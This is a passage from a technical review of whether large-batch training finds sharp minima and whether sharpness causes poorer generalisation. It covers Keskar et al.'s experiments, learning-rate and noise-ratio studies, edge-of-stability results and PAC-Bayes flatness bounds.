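The paper's best-known figures plot the loss along a straight line through a small-batch solution and a large-batch one. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, had introduced such plots to study the path of training. If x_s and x_ℓ are the weights of the small-batch and large-batch solutions, the plot shows the loss at

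α·x_ℓ + (1 − α)·x_s

for a range of values of α. At α = 0 this is the small-batch network and at α = 1 the large-batch network. At α = 0.5 every weight is halfway between its two values, and beyond α = 1 the line continues out the other side of the large-batch solution.

For each network, Keskar and colleagues picked one pair of solutions at random and plotted loss and accuracy on both the training and test data. In every case, the valley around the large-batch solution was much narrower. Grambow, Groh and Kumar (2018) write in their MIT lecture notes, *Towards Understanding SGD*, that the plot for F2 shows the small-batch solution in a much wider valley, with accuracy falling very quickly beyond α = 1.

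A straight line might be a special case, so Keskar and colleagues also followed a curve,

sin(απ/2)·x_ℓ + cos(απ/2)·x_s.

This curve passes through the same two solutions at α = 0 and α = 1. If the two weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles, every point on the curve has that same length, whereas the midpoint of the straight line is about 30% shorter. The large-batch solution looked sharper on this path too.

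The plots are easy to grasp, but each shows only one path through a space with a huge number of dimensions, so Keskar and colleagues added the box measure. The plots can also mislead when the two networks have weights of different sizes, a problem discussed below with the theorems. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) showed that adding a penalty on large weights reversed which solution looked sharper.

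### Gradient noise as the explanation

Keskar and colleagues argued that small batches avoid sharp minima because their gradient estimates are noisy. The noise pushes the weights out of sharp valleys until they reach a valley wide enough to hold them. With a large batch the noise is too weak to do this, so training stays in whatever sharp valley it enters.

The one-weight example from earlier shows the idea. Take two valleys with loss ½hw², one with h = 1 and the other with h = 100, and suppose that the walls of both are 0.5 high. The edge of the flat valley is then at a distance of 1 from the bottom, and the edge of the sharp one at 0.1. An error in the gradient that moves the weight by 0.2 throws it out of the sharp valley but not out of the flat one. Raising the batch size from 256 to 5,000 divides the typical error by √(5,000/256), or about 4.4. With plain SGD and the same learning rate,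 the push is now about 0.045, which is too small to leave either valley. (Adam also adjusts the size of each step, so the numbers would be different in Keskar's experiments.)

If this account is right, there should be a batch size above which the noise is too weak to have this effect. Keskar and colleagues trained F2 and C1 for 100 epochs at a range of batch sizes and found that test accuracy dropped markedly above about 15,000 for F2 (about 2% of the training data) and 500 for C1 (about 1%). Grambow and colleagues think such thresholds very likely depend on other settings, such as the learning rate.

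Sharpness also rose with batch size, but much more slowly from around the same threshold. This fits the account imperfectly, because sharpness had already increased at batch sizes that still gave good accuracy, and the large drop in accuracy came as sharpness was levelling off. Perhaps networks lose accuracy only once sharpness passes some level, but the experiment was not designed to test this. The experiment also held the number of epochs fixed. For C1, 100 epochs give 10,000 updates at a batch size of 500 but only 1,000 at a batch size of 5,000, so a shortage of updates could also produce a threshold.

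Keskar and colleagues ran a warm-start experiment to find out when in training the noise matters. They trained a network for 100 epochs with batches of 0.25% of the training data (125 images on CIFAR-10) and saved the weights after every epoch. They then started a large-batch run of another 100 epochs from each of the 100 saved networks.

Large-batch runs that started from weights trained with small batches for only a few epochs did no better than usual, and their solutions were still sharp. When the runs started after more small-batch epochs, accuracy rose and sharpness fell, until the solutions were about as accurate as those from small-batch training alone. Keskar and colleagues concluded that small-batch training explores until it reaches a flat region, after which large batches can complete the training. They suggested training with small batches for the first few epochs and then switching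 to large ones, either gradually or all at once.

The experiment shows that large-batch training can keep a good solution once small-batch training has found one, but not that flatness made the solution good. A large-batch run that starts from a late epoch of small-batch training begins near a network that is already accurate and flat, and it may just keep both properties. The small-batch phase also adds many extra updates along with its noise.

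Small-batch training also ended 3 to 10 times as far from the starting weights as large-batch training did. This fits the idea that large-batch training settles into a nearby minimum, but the number of updates could again explain at least part of the difference. The distance covered by a random walk with equal steps grows with the square root of the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, small-batch training makes almost 20 times as many updates per epoch, so a random walk would go about 4.4 times as far in the same number of epochs.

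Earlier researchers had already argued that large-batch training generalises poorly because it goes to the nearest minimum. Keskar and colleagues pointed out that there is no obvious reason why a nearby minimum should be a bad one, and proposed sharpness as the reason. They tracked sharpness as the training loss fell, for one run each of F2 and C1. Large and small batches gave similar values near the start, when the loss was high. As the loss fell, sharpness rose quickly with large batches, while with small batches it stayed roughly constant and then declined.

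These results are consistent with noise driving the weights out of sharp valleys, but they include no direct observation of an escape. Sagun and colleagues question whether there are separate valleys to escape from. They evaluated the loss along the straight line between a small-batch and a large-batch solution and found that the two lay in the same basin, even though they differed in quality. They argue that the bottom of the loss surface is flat in so many directions that solutions which look separate are often connected. If so, small-batch training may move the weights through a connected low region towards its flatter parts, instead of across barriers between valleys. Noise could still cause this movement, so the noise account would need to change but would not be refuted. Keskar and colleagues left open whether anyone could prove that large-batch methods converge to sharp minima.

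### Attempts to fix large-batch training

If sharpness causes the large-batch generalisation gap, a remedy that closes the gap should also make the solutions much flatter. Keskar and colleagues tried several remedies and measured both generalisation and sharpness, although they were trying to improve large-batch training, not to test the causal claim.

The first was data augmentation, which alters the training images at random so that the network rarely sees the same one twice. They flipped images horizontally, rotated them by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to a fifth of their size. They did this for the four convolutional networks and compared the results with small-batch training on images altered the same way.

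They also tried conservative training, which gets more out of each batch before moving to the next. Ordinary training takes one step per batch. Conservative training instead looks for weights x that make

(loss on the batch at x) + (λ/2)·‖x − x_k‖²

small, where x_k is the current setting of the weights. The second term discourages large moves away from x_k. Keskar and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and took three Adam steps on each batch. They compared the results with ordinary small-batch training.

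Each cell in the table gives the large-batch gap in percentage points, followed by the sharpness of the large-batch solution. A negative gap means the large-batch network was more accurate.

| Network | No remedy | Data augmentation | Conservative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.22; 205 | not tried | −0.09; 232 |
| F2 | 4.57; 311 | not tried | 2.08; 928 |
| C1 | 2.78; 707 | 1.13; 232 | 1.63; 520 |
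| C2 | 1.98; 925 | −0.44; 469 | 0.75; 632 |
| C3 | 3.13; 259 | 1.52; 104 | 3.60; 338 |
| C4 | 5.27; 422 | −2.83; 271 | 0.57; 355 |

Augmentation removed the gap on C2, where large batches reached 90.26% and small batches 89.82%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The large-batch solution still had a sharpness of 469, against 8.7 for the small-batch C2 in the main experiment. Keskar and colleagues did not report the sharpness of the small-batch networks trained with augmentation, saying that it was similar to before. The C4 result looks even more striking but a little odd, because augmentation raised large-batch accuracy by 8 points and left small-batch accuracy unchanged at about 63%.

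Conservative training narrowed the gap on five of the six networks but not on C3. On C4 it removed almost 90% of the gap, yet sharpness fell only from 422 to 355, still about 28 times the small-batch value. On F2, accuracy rose by 2.5 points while sharpness tripled.

A third approach was to attack sharpness directly. Robust optimisation would choose the weights x that minimise

the largest value of f(x + Δx) over all changes Δx of length at most ε,

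so that training lowers the loss across a whole neighbourhood and not only at one point. Keskar and colleagues found this far too expensive, because every step would require solving a large optimisation problem of its own. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), covered in a later section, is a cheap approximation to the same idea. They turned instead to two methods that make networks robust to changes in their inputs. One was adversarial training, which adds training examples altered on purpose to mislead the network, and the other was stability training. Neither improved test accuracy or reduced sharpness, so they provide no evidence about what happens when sharpness alone goes down.

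### Whether sharpness causes the gap

The paper's conclusion states that convergence to sharp minima "is the cause for the poor generalization of large-batch methods" (claim 3). The results of the paper's own remedies are hard to reconcile with this claim. Large-batch C4 networks with conservative training were nearly as accurate as small-batch ones but still very sharp. If sharpness at that level lowered accuracy by 5 points, most of the accuracy gap should have remained.

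Some results do fit the hypothesis. With augmentation, sharpness fell on all four networks as accuracy rose. With conservative training, sharpness and accuracy moved in opposite directions on four of the six networks, and on one of the two exceptions (F1) the change in sharpness was much smaller than the variation between runs. So sharpness may account for part of the gap. It is also possible that some other form of sharpness matters and that the box measure tracks it poorly, in which case high values after a remedy would be weaker evidence against the hypothesis. But both remedies could improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to sharpness. Augmentation gives the network more varied examples, and conservative training takes three steps per batch instead of one, which partly makes up for the shortage of updates.

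Keskar and colleagues instead took the remaining sharpness as a sign that the remedies had not fully solved the problem, and suggested that the augmented networks might be sensitive to images outside both the training and test sets. That could be true of images from a different source. But the test set estimates the error on new images from the same source, and on C2 it showed no disadvantage for the augmented networks.

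The main experiments cannot settle the matter either, because they vary only the batch size, which changes the noise, the number of updates and the distance travelled along with the sharpness. The paper therefore establishes a correlation between sharpness and test accuracy as batch size changes. Comparing the five runs at each batch size would have shown whether sharper runs also had lower test accuracy when batch size was fixed, but Keskar and colleagues reported only the averages and standard deviations of those runs.

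## Later experiments on batch size and learning rate

Keskar and colleagues appear to have used the same Adam settings for both batch sizes. On CIFAR-10, their large-batch runs made 10 updates per epoch, compared with 196 for the small-batch runs, and each update was less noisy. If adjusting the learning rate or the length of training restores accuracy, then the large-batch runs' lower accuracy comes at least partly from those settings and not from the batch size itself.

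### The noise ratio

The learning rate matters here because it multiplies the noise in the gradient as well as the gradient itself. Suppose the gradients of single examples vary around their average with variance C. The average over a batch of B examples then has variance C/B, and an update with learning rate η adds a random movement of variance η²C/B. With half the learning rate, training needs twice as many updates to travel equally far along the gradient. If T is the sum of the learning rates over all updates, there are T/η updates, and their random movements add up to a variance of

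(T/η) · (η²C/B) = T · (η/B) · C.

For a given T, the noise depends on the learning rate η and the batch size B only through the noise ratio, η/B. With η = 0.1, increasing the batch size from 256 to 5,000 lowers this ratio about twentyfold, from 0.00039 to 0.00002. Raising the learning rate to 1.95 would restore the original ratio.

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, treated SGD as a continuous random process and derived the ratio of learning rate to batch size as a measure of its noise. They trained VGG-11, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, then with both five times as large, and the learning curves were nearly the same. They also trained small fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. In networks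 trained at a higher ratio, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was smaller and validation accuracy was better. Validation accuracy was similar for different batch sizes at the same ratio.

A single weight shows why the ratio might affect sharpness. Near a minimum with curvature h, noisy updates keep the weight jittering around the lowest point, with a variance of about ηC/(2hB). The average loss is ½h times this variance, or ηC/(4B). Jastrzębski and colleagues assumed that the gradient noise has the same structure as the Hessian, which here means C = h. Summed over all directions, the average loss is then

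(η/4B) · tr(H).

For the loss to stay around 0.01, the trace has to be about 100 at the small-batch ratio above, but it can be 2,000 at the large-batch ratio. A noisier run can therefore reach the same low loss only in a flatter region.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that C = H. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, agreed that the ratio is a main factor in how SGD behaves, but found that the relationship Jastrzębski and colleagues proposed may not hold outside the special case they considered.

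Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reached nearly the same quantity, ηN/B, where N is the number of training examples. They trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images, using a fixed learning rate and 10,000 updates for every batch size. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size and fell as the batch grew towards all 1,000 images. Since every run made the same number of updates, the fall can't be explained by larger batches getting fewer updates.

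If there is a best noise ratio, the best batch size should rise in proportion to the learning rate. Smith and Le found that it did, over two orders of magnitude. They also found that a penalty on large weights shrank the large-batch gap considerably, so noise was not the only way to recover the lost accuracy.

### Restoring the noise and the updates

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, tried to close the gap with three changes, added one at a time. They used batches of 4,096 for large-batch training and 128 for small-batch training (256 for the Wide ResNet). They trained with SGD plus momentum, which carries part of each update into the next.

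The first change was to scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. For a batch 32 times as large, this multiplies the learning rate by about 5.7 and keeps η²/B, and so the variance of a single update, the same.

Next they added ghost batch normalisation. Ordinary batch normalisation computes statistics from each batch, and these become less noisy as the batch grows. The ghost version splits the large batch into groups of 128 and normalises each group separately during training, which keeps the statistics as noisy as in small-batch training.

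Finally, they lengthened training until the large-batch run made as many updates as the small-batch run. With a batch 32 times as large, this takes 32 times as many epochs. The table shows validation accuracy as each change is added to the previous ones.

| Network | Data | Small batch | Large batch | Scaled learning rate | Plus ghost normalisation | Plus equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
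| F1 | MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| C1 | CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.40% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-44 | CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.10% | 88.60% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| C3 | CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.50% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

F1, C1 and C3 are Keskar's designs. With all three changes, large-batch training did at least as well as small-batch training on five of the six networks and was 0.13 points behind on the other. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that the small number of updates causes the gap, not the batch size.

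The noise calculation suggests why scaling the learning rate was not enough alone. The scaled rate gives each update the right amount of noise, but a run with the usual number of epochs makes only a thirty-second as many updates, so the total variance is still 32 times too small. Training for more epochs makes up the difference, but it also trains the network on every image 32 times as often, so the last column does not compare equal amounts of computation.

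Hoffer and colleagues also restored the noise without changing the learning rate. They multiplied each example's gradient by a random number with mean 1, and chose the spread to match the noise of a small batch. This worked about as well as the higher learning rate. Other kinds of noise, such as random changes to the labels, did not help, which suggests that the structure of the noise matters as well as its size.

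Their explanation still involved flat minima. They found that the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, and suggested that the weights have to travel far to reach a flat minimum. The experiment shows how to recover the accuracy, but they did not report the sharpness of their networks, so we can't tell whether the recovered networks were flatter.

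Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook soon closed the gap on a much larger dataset without adding updates. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They used 90 epochs for every batch size, or about 450,000 updates with batches of 256 and 14,000 with batches of 8,192.

Goyal et al. (2017) multiplied the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. This keeps the noise ratio (learning rate over batch size) constant, but their argument for the rule did not involve noise. If the gradient barely changes over k small steps, one step k times as long, using all k batches, ends up in almost the same place. Early in training the gradient changes quickly and the argument fails, so they used a warm-up, starting at the small-batch learning rate and raising it gradually over five epochs.

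| Batch size | Learning rate | Warm-up | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | none | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | none | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 × √32 | gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | none | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | five epochs at 0.1 | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | gradual | 23.74% |

With the learning rate left at 0.1, the larger batch raised the error by 18 percentage points. With the scaled rate and a gradual warm-up, it raised the error by 0.14 points, about as much as the variation between runs. Goyal and colleagues also normalised over groups of 32 images at every batch size, so the larger batch did not reduce the noise from batch normalisation either.

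The rule stopped working above a batch size of 8,192. Validation error was 24.79% at about 16,000, and training diverged beyond about 65,000. In the runs with higher validation error, training error was higher too, so Goyal and colleagues attributed the problem to difficulties in optimisation rather than poor generalisation. The gap Keskar reported was different, because most of the large-batch networks in that study had fitted the training data almost perfectly.

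Other changes to the training recipe raised the usable batch size. In *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, Akiba and Suzuki (2017) trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with a batch size of about 32,000 and reached 74.9% accuracy, about 1.5 points below the small-batch accuracy that Goyal and colleagues reported. They used a different optimiser at the start of training, a slower initial learning-rate schedule and a modified batch normalisation.

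No single rule for scaling the learning rate with batch size worked in every case. Hoffer and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size worked less well than scaling it with the square root of the batch size. On ImageNet, however, the square-root rule lowered performance by 2.6 points.

### Tuning each batch size separately

A fixed rule for choosing training settings can favour one batch size over another, so it is fairer to tune the settings separately for each batch size. Shallue, Lee and Antognini (2018) did this in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, training 168,160 models on 35 combinations of dataset, network and training algorithm. They counted the updates needed to reach a target error on new data. They found no evidence that larger batches reduce performance on new data, and concluded that differences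 in tuning and compute budget could largely explain why earlier work disagreed.

Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reached a different conclusion after their own careful tuning. On a range of popular models, small or moderately large batches gave substantially better test accuracy than very large ones, even when both runs made the same number of updates and the large-batch run reached a lower training loss.

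The two results may be compatible, because a large-batch run can reach a fixed target error and still fall short of the best error that a small batch achieves. Smith and colleagues found this gap at very large batch sizes and attribute it to the noise in SGD. The gap is important for the sharpness hypothesis because neither slow optimisation nor a shortage of updates can explain it.

Explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate constraints added to the training procedure, can replace the sampling noise in SGD, at least on CIFAR-10. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed this noise by using the entire training set as one batch. With explicit regularisation, this performed about as well as a strong SGD baseline. They suspect that large-batch training seems difficult partly because researchers have spent far more effort tuning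 small-batch training.

### The learning rate limits the largest eigenvalue

Full-batch training also makes it possible to study the learning rate on its own. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, as explained earlier, each update multiplies a weight's displacement x from the minimum by 1 − ηh, because the gradient is hx. The displacement shrinks only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which for positive h means

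h < 2/η.

With h = 20, a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies x by −0.8 at each update, and after ten updates the distance from the minimum is about a tenth of what it was at the start. A learning rate of 0.11 multiplies x by −1.2, so the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum and after ten updates is about six times as far away as it started. With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so training on a quadratic loss is stable only if the largest eigenvalue is below 2/η.

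In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that training typically reaches this limit even at sensible learning rates. In one experiment they trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a learning rate of 0.01 and all the images in every update. The largest eigenvalue rose until it reached 2/0.01 = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as the quadratic calculation predicts, and about 215 updates later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. The loss kept falling, though unevenly, and the largest eigenvalue stayed at or just above 200.

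Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. They saw it in networks with many designs, including a small language model. To check that the learning rate was limiting the largest eigenvalue, they lowered the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run. The eigenvalue immediately started rising again and stopped near the new limit of 300.

In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to follow the gradient almost continuously, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The same network can be trained at a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit on that eigenvalue is 12.5. Neither run has any batch noise, so the learning rate alone can change a network's sharpness by a factor of more than 100.

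The limit is not exact for ordinary SGD, where the largest eigenvalue does not settle at a value predictable from the training settings. Cohen and colleagues do confirm that smaller batches and higher learning rates both lead to flatter regions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, explains that full-batch training drives the largest eigenvalue up to 2/η, while batch noise usually holds it lower, so SGD tends to give flatter solutions at the same learning rate. If the learning rate rises with the batch size, the 2/η limit falls and the large-batch network no longer has to be sharper.

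A limit on the largest eigenvalue does not by itself explain better accuracy, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim that it does. According to *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025), gradient descent with a large learning rate can meet the limit either by learning a smoother function or by making more confident predictions. Greater confidence lowers the curvature of the cross-entropy loss, as explained earlier, but does not change which class the network predicts.

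### Accuracy past the stability limit

In *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, Wang and Roberts (2024) tested whether higher learning rates improve accuracy when there is no batch noise, comparing rates below and above the stability limit. They trained 235 fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and 120 small VGG networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, always with the full batch and until training accuracy exceeded 99.99%. Validation accuracy hardly changed with the learning rate while training was stable. It rose sharply once the rate passed the stability limit, then fell again at extreme rates.

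A larger VGG network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 67.1% accuracy at a learning rate of 0.1 and 73.6% at 3.2. Over the same range, a ResNet-20 improved from 83.7% to 87.3% when trained on a set made ten times as large by adding fixed, altered copies of the images. Training diverged at a learning rate of 6.4.

A network with two weights shows how instability can move training to a flatter region. In one of Wang and Roberts's examples, the loss is (θ₁θ₂)², and training starts at θ₁ = −0.1 and θ₂ = 10. The curvature along θ₁ is 2θ₂² = 200, so the highest stable learning rate is 0.01. At 0.011, θ₁ changes sign at every update and grows in magnitude. Each update also shrinks θ₂ slightly, and the shrinkage speeds up as θ₁ grows. After 14 updates, θ₁ has a magnitude of about 0.73 and θ₂ has fallen to about 9.5. The curvature along θ₁ is then about 180, just below the stability limit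 of 2/0.011 ≈ 182, and the oscillation begins to die down.

In real networks, Wang and Roberts found that the return to stability was more sudden. They also observed that the steepest directions rotate during an unstable phase, and conjecture that this rotation lets the weights reach flatter regions. In a later version of the work, *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent* (2025), they report that the flattening also occurs with SGD, where its effect outweighs that of batch noise. The journal *Neural Networks* published the work in 2026.

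Higher learning rates gave both flatter networks and better accuracy, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Wang and Roberts doubt that sharpness is the cause. When they kept the learning rate fixed and varied only the starting weights, they found in preliminary results that sharpness could fail to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

Sharpness and test accuracy can also fall together when the learning rate is too high. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports runs of a small CIFAR-10 network with a batch size of 128. As the learning rate rose from 0.01 to 0.1, sharpness continued to fall, but test accuracy dropped from 80.7% to 60.9%. The network had not converged properly at the higher rate, so this is not a fair comparison of two minima, but it does show that a failed run can produce a low sharpness value.

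### When gradient noise leads to sharper minima

Keskar's explanation assumes that gradient noise moves the weights towards flat regions. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, analysed a model in which it can do the reverse. They build on earlier results that SGD with a small learning rate behaves as if it minimised

training loss + (η/4) · (average squared length of the batch gradient).

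At a minimum the full gradient is zero, so only differences between the gradients of individual examples contribute to the second term, which is then proportional to the noise ratio η/B. Among minima with equal training loss, SGD therefore ends up where these gradients vary least. Xu and colleagues point out that such minima don't always have the lowest curvature.

Their model is a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices. It is trained on labels that contain random noise, and the amount of noise can differ between outputs. Many combinations of weights can produce the same overall function, and some of them are arbitrarily sharp, so the model can end up in a wide range of minima.

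Suppose a network has two layers, two inputs and two outputs, and each output should equal the corresponding input. The flattest solution uses a weight of 1 in both layers for each output, and the trace of its Hessian is 8. SGD ends at this solution if the label noise is equally large for both outputs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for one output and 10 for the other, their formula gives a trace of 18.7. With standard deviations of 1 and 100, it gives about 146.

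The extra sharpness comes from the low-noise output. Its signal in the middle of the network also enters the gradients of the weights leading to the noisy output. Shrinking that signal makes those gradients vary less, but the next layer then needs a larger weight to produce the right output. With noise levels of 1 and 10, the two weights for the low-noise output are about 0.37 and 2.67 instead of 1 and 1. Their product is still 1, but the loss is sharper.

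Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with nonlinear networks, including transformers, the type of network used in most language models. Solutions became sharper as the label noise grew more uneven. The sharpening stopped when they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch training, which links the sharpening to SGD's noise.

Their theory assumes a small learning rate and reasonably stable training, so it does not cover the edge of stability. It also assumes that some error remains at the end of training. Keskar's image networks fitted nearly all their labels, which leaves little gradient noise, so the result does not overturn those measurements. But it shows that the link between gradient noise and flatness depends on the data.

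Language models are a more natural case, because no model can predict the next word with certainty. Common words such as "the" are often easy to predict, while nouns and verbs are much harder, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this uneven noise could help explain why transformers become sharper in training. They did not test this conjecture on a large language model. In pretraining, a language model is typically trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so its training loss is close to its loss on new text. This leaves little room for a large-batch gap, in which large-batch training fits the training data as well as small-batch training but does worse on new data. The main drawback of an oversized batch is instead that the model learns less from each example.

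### Sharpness as a cause of the gap

Claim 1, that large batches lead to sharper minima, is well supported when the learning rate stays the same. The effect depends more on the noise ratio and the learning rate than on batch size itself, since raising the learning rate along with the batch can offset it. In Xu and colleagues' model, there may be exceptions even at a fixed learning rate when label noise is uneven.

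Claim 3, that sharpness causes the lost accuracy, has less support. Hoffer, Goyal and their colleagues removed similar gaps by changing the training settings, so most of the gap that Keskar and colleagues observed probably came from settings that did not suit the larger batch. Those changes may still have worked by reducing sharpness, since a higher learning rate usually makes a network flatter, but neither group measured sharpness. The learning rate could equally affect sharpness and accuracy separately. Varying the learning rate can't distinguish these explanations any better than varying the batch size could. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) also cautions that a correlation between flatness and generalisation does not establish a cause.

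## What theorems show: flatness bounds and the rescaling objection

Theorems provide a different kind of evidence from these experiments because a proof requires explicit conditions under which flatness guarantees low test error.

The best-known results of this kind are PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds, which go back to David McAllester's work in the 1990s. They apply to a version of the trained network in which every weight receives fresh random noise before each prediction.

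### The PAC-Bayes bound

Let w be the trained weights, and let the noise on each weight be Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Choose a reference point w₀ before seeing the training data, for example the random weights from which training starts. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples,

test error with noise ≤ training error with noise + √{ [‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + ln(m/δ)] / [2(m − 1)] }.

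Both errors are averages over the noise. The terms on the right work as follows:

- The training error with noise reflects sharpness. For a flat network it stays close to the ordinary training error, while a sharp network starts to make mistakes.
- The distance term, ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²), compares two distributions of weights: the noisy weights around w, and a "prior" with equally strong noise around w₀. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which is small when the two clouds of weights overlap heavily.
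- The term ln(m/δ) is the price of a guarantee that fails with probability at most δ. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05 it is about 14, which is usually negligible.
- The divisor 2(m − 1) tightens the bound as the number of examples grows.

Suppose a network has 50,000 training examples and a squared distance of 100 from its starting weights, and makes hardly any training errors with noise of σ = 0.05. The distance term is 100/(2 × 0.0025) = 20,000, and the square root, which acts as a penalty, is √(20,014/99,998) ≈ 0.45, so the noisy network's test error is at most about 45%. If the network is sharper and its training errors stay rare only up to σ = 0.02, the distance term is 125,000 and the penalty is about 1.1. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative, or "vacuous".

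As *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* explains, a flat minimum tightens the bound because the network can tolerate a lot of noise while its loss stays low. But the penalty depends on both flatness and distance. A sharp network that tolerates only σ = 0.02 also gets a penalty of 0.45 if its squared distance is 16 instead of 100. A flat network that tolerates σ = 0.05 gets a penalty of 1.1 if its squared distance is 625, which makes the bound vacuous.

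A rough calculation shows how the two trade off. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1 and the quadratic formula holds, so that noise raises the training loss by ½σ² · tr(H). More noise raises this term and lowers the penalty. At the best σ, ignoring the logarithm, the two add up to

1.5 × [tr(H) · ‖w − w₀‖² / (4m)]^(1/3).

With a squared distance of 100 and 50,000 examples, this is about 0.26 for a trace of 10 and 1.19 for a trace of 1,000. The trace and the squared distance enter only as a product, so halving the trace gains nothing if the squared distance doubles. (Strictly, the prior has to be fixed before training, and σ is part of it. But one can try many values of σ at the cost of a slightly larger logarithmic term.)

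### The first informative bounds for deep networks

For years, generalisation bounds for networks of realistic size were vacuous. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy obtained what they believed were the first nonvacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. Their working hypothesis was that SGD finds good solutions only where a large volume of nearby weights is almost as good.

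Langford and Caruana had tried a similar approach in the early 2000s on networks with two hidden units, testing how far each weight could move before the training error rose. This doesn't work in a large network, because most single weights have almost no effect on the error. Dziugaite and Roy instead searched for all the noise levels together:

1. They trained fully connected networks with SGD on 55,000 MNIST digits, merged into two classes (0–4 and 5–9).
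2. They gave each weight its own noise level and centred the prior on the random starting weights.
3. They adjusted the weights and the noise levels by gradient descent to make the PAC-Bayes bound as low as possible, drawing fresh noise at every step.

The table shows the results. Test error is for the original network without noise, and the bound applies to the noisy one.

| Hidden units per layer | Labels | Weights | Test error | KL divergence | Bound on test error |
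|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | true | 471,000 | 1.8% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1,200 | true | 943,000 | 1.8% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 300, 300 | true | 326,000 | 1.5% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 600, 600 | true | 832,000 | 1.6% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 1,200, 1,200 | true | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 600, 600, 600 | true | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 600 | random | 472,000 | 50.8% | 201,131 | vacuous |

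For the first network, the simple formula above would give about 25%. Dziugaite and Roy used a tighter version of the theorem, which helps when the training error is close to zero.

With true labels, the noisy networks had test errors of 3.2% to 3.5%. The bounds are five to seven times as high, but still far below the 50% error of random guessing. With random labels, the KL divergence was almost 40 times as large as for the same design with true labels, even though the noisy network misclassified about 11% of its training examples. The bound therefore distinguishes a network that learned to generalise from one that only memorised.

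The bound's ranking of the six networks trained on true labels does not match their ranking by test error. The three-layer network had the lowest test error but the second-highest bound, while the smallest one-layer network had the lowest bound and tied for the highest test error. The differences in test error are small, so this is a weak test, but it shows that an informative bound can still rank networks poorly.

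The experiment also supports the idea that SGD lands in a wide region of low error. The original SGD solution stayed well inside the distribution of noisy weights that Dziugaite and Roy found, except with random labels, where the optimisation moved the solution considerably. But the guarantee covers only the noisy network, and extending it to the network without noise requires further assumptions. A low bound for a particular network also does not show that flatness caused the low error, because the bound depends on the distance from the starting weights too.

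### Sharpness needs a norm beside it

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, rearranged the PAC-Bayes bound to show the role of sharpness separately. With the prior centred at zero, the expected test loss of the noisy network is at most

training loss + average-case sharpness + a penalty that grows with ‖w‖²/σ².

Here ‖w‖ is the norm, or length, of the weight vector. Average-case sharpness is one of two terms that depend on the solution, and a network can have a low value of one and a high value of the other.

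Neyshabur and colleagues tested sharpness alone by training VGG networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with true or random labels. A useful measure should be higher for the networks that memorised random labels. Keskar's box measure was higher for them in some comparisons but lower in others.

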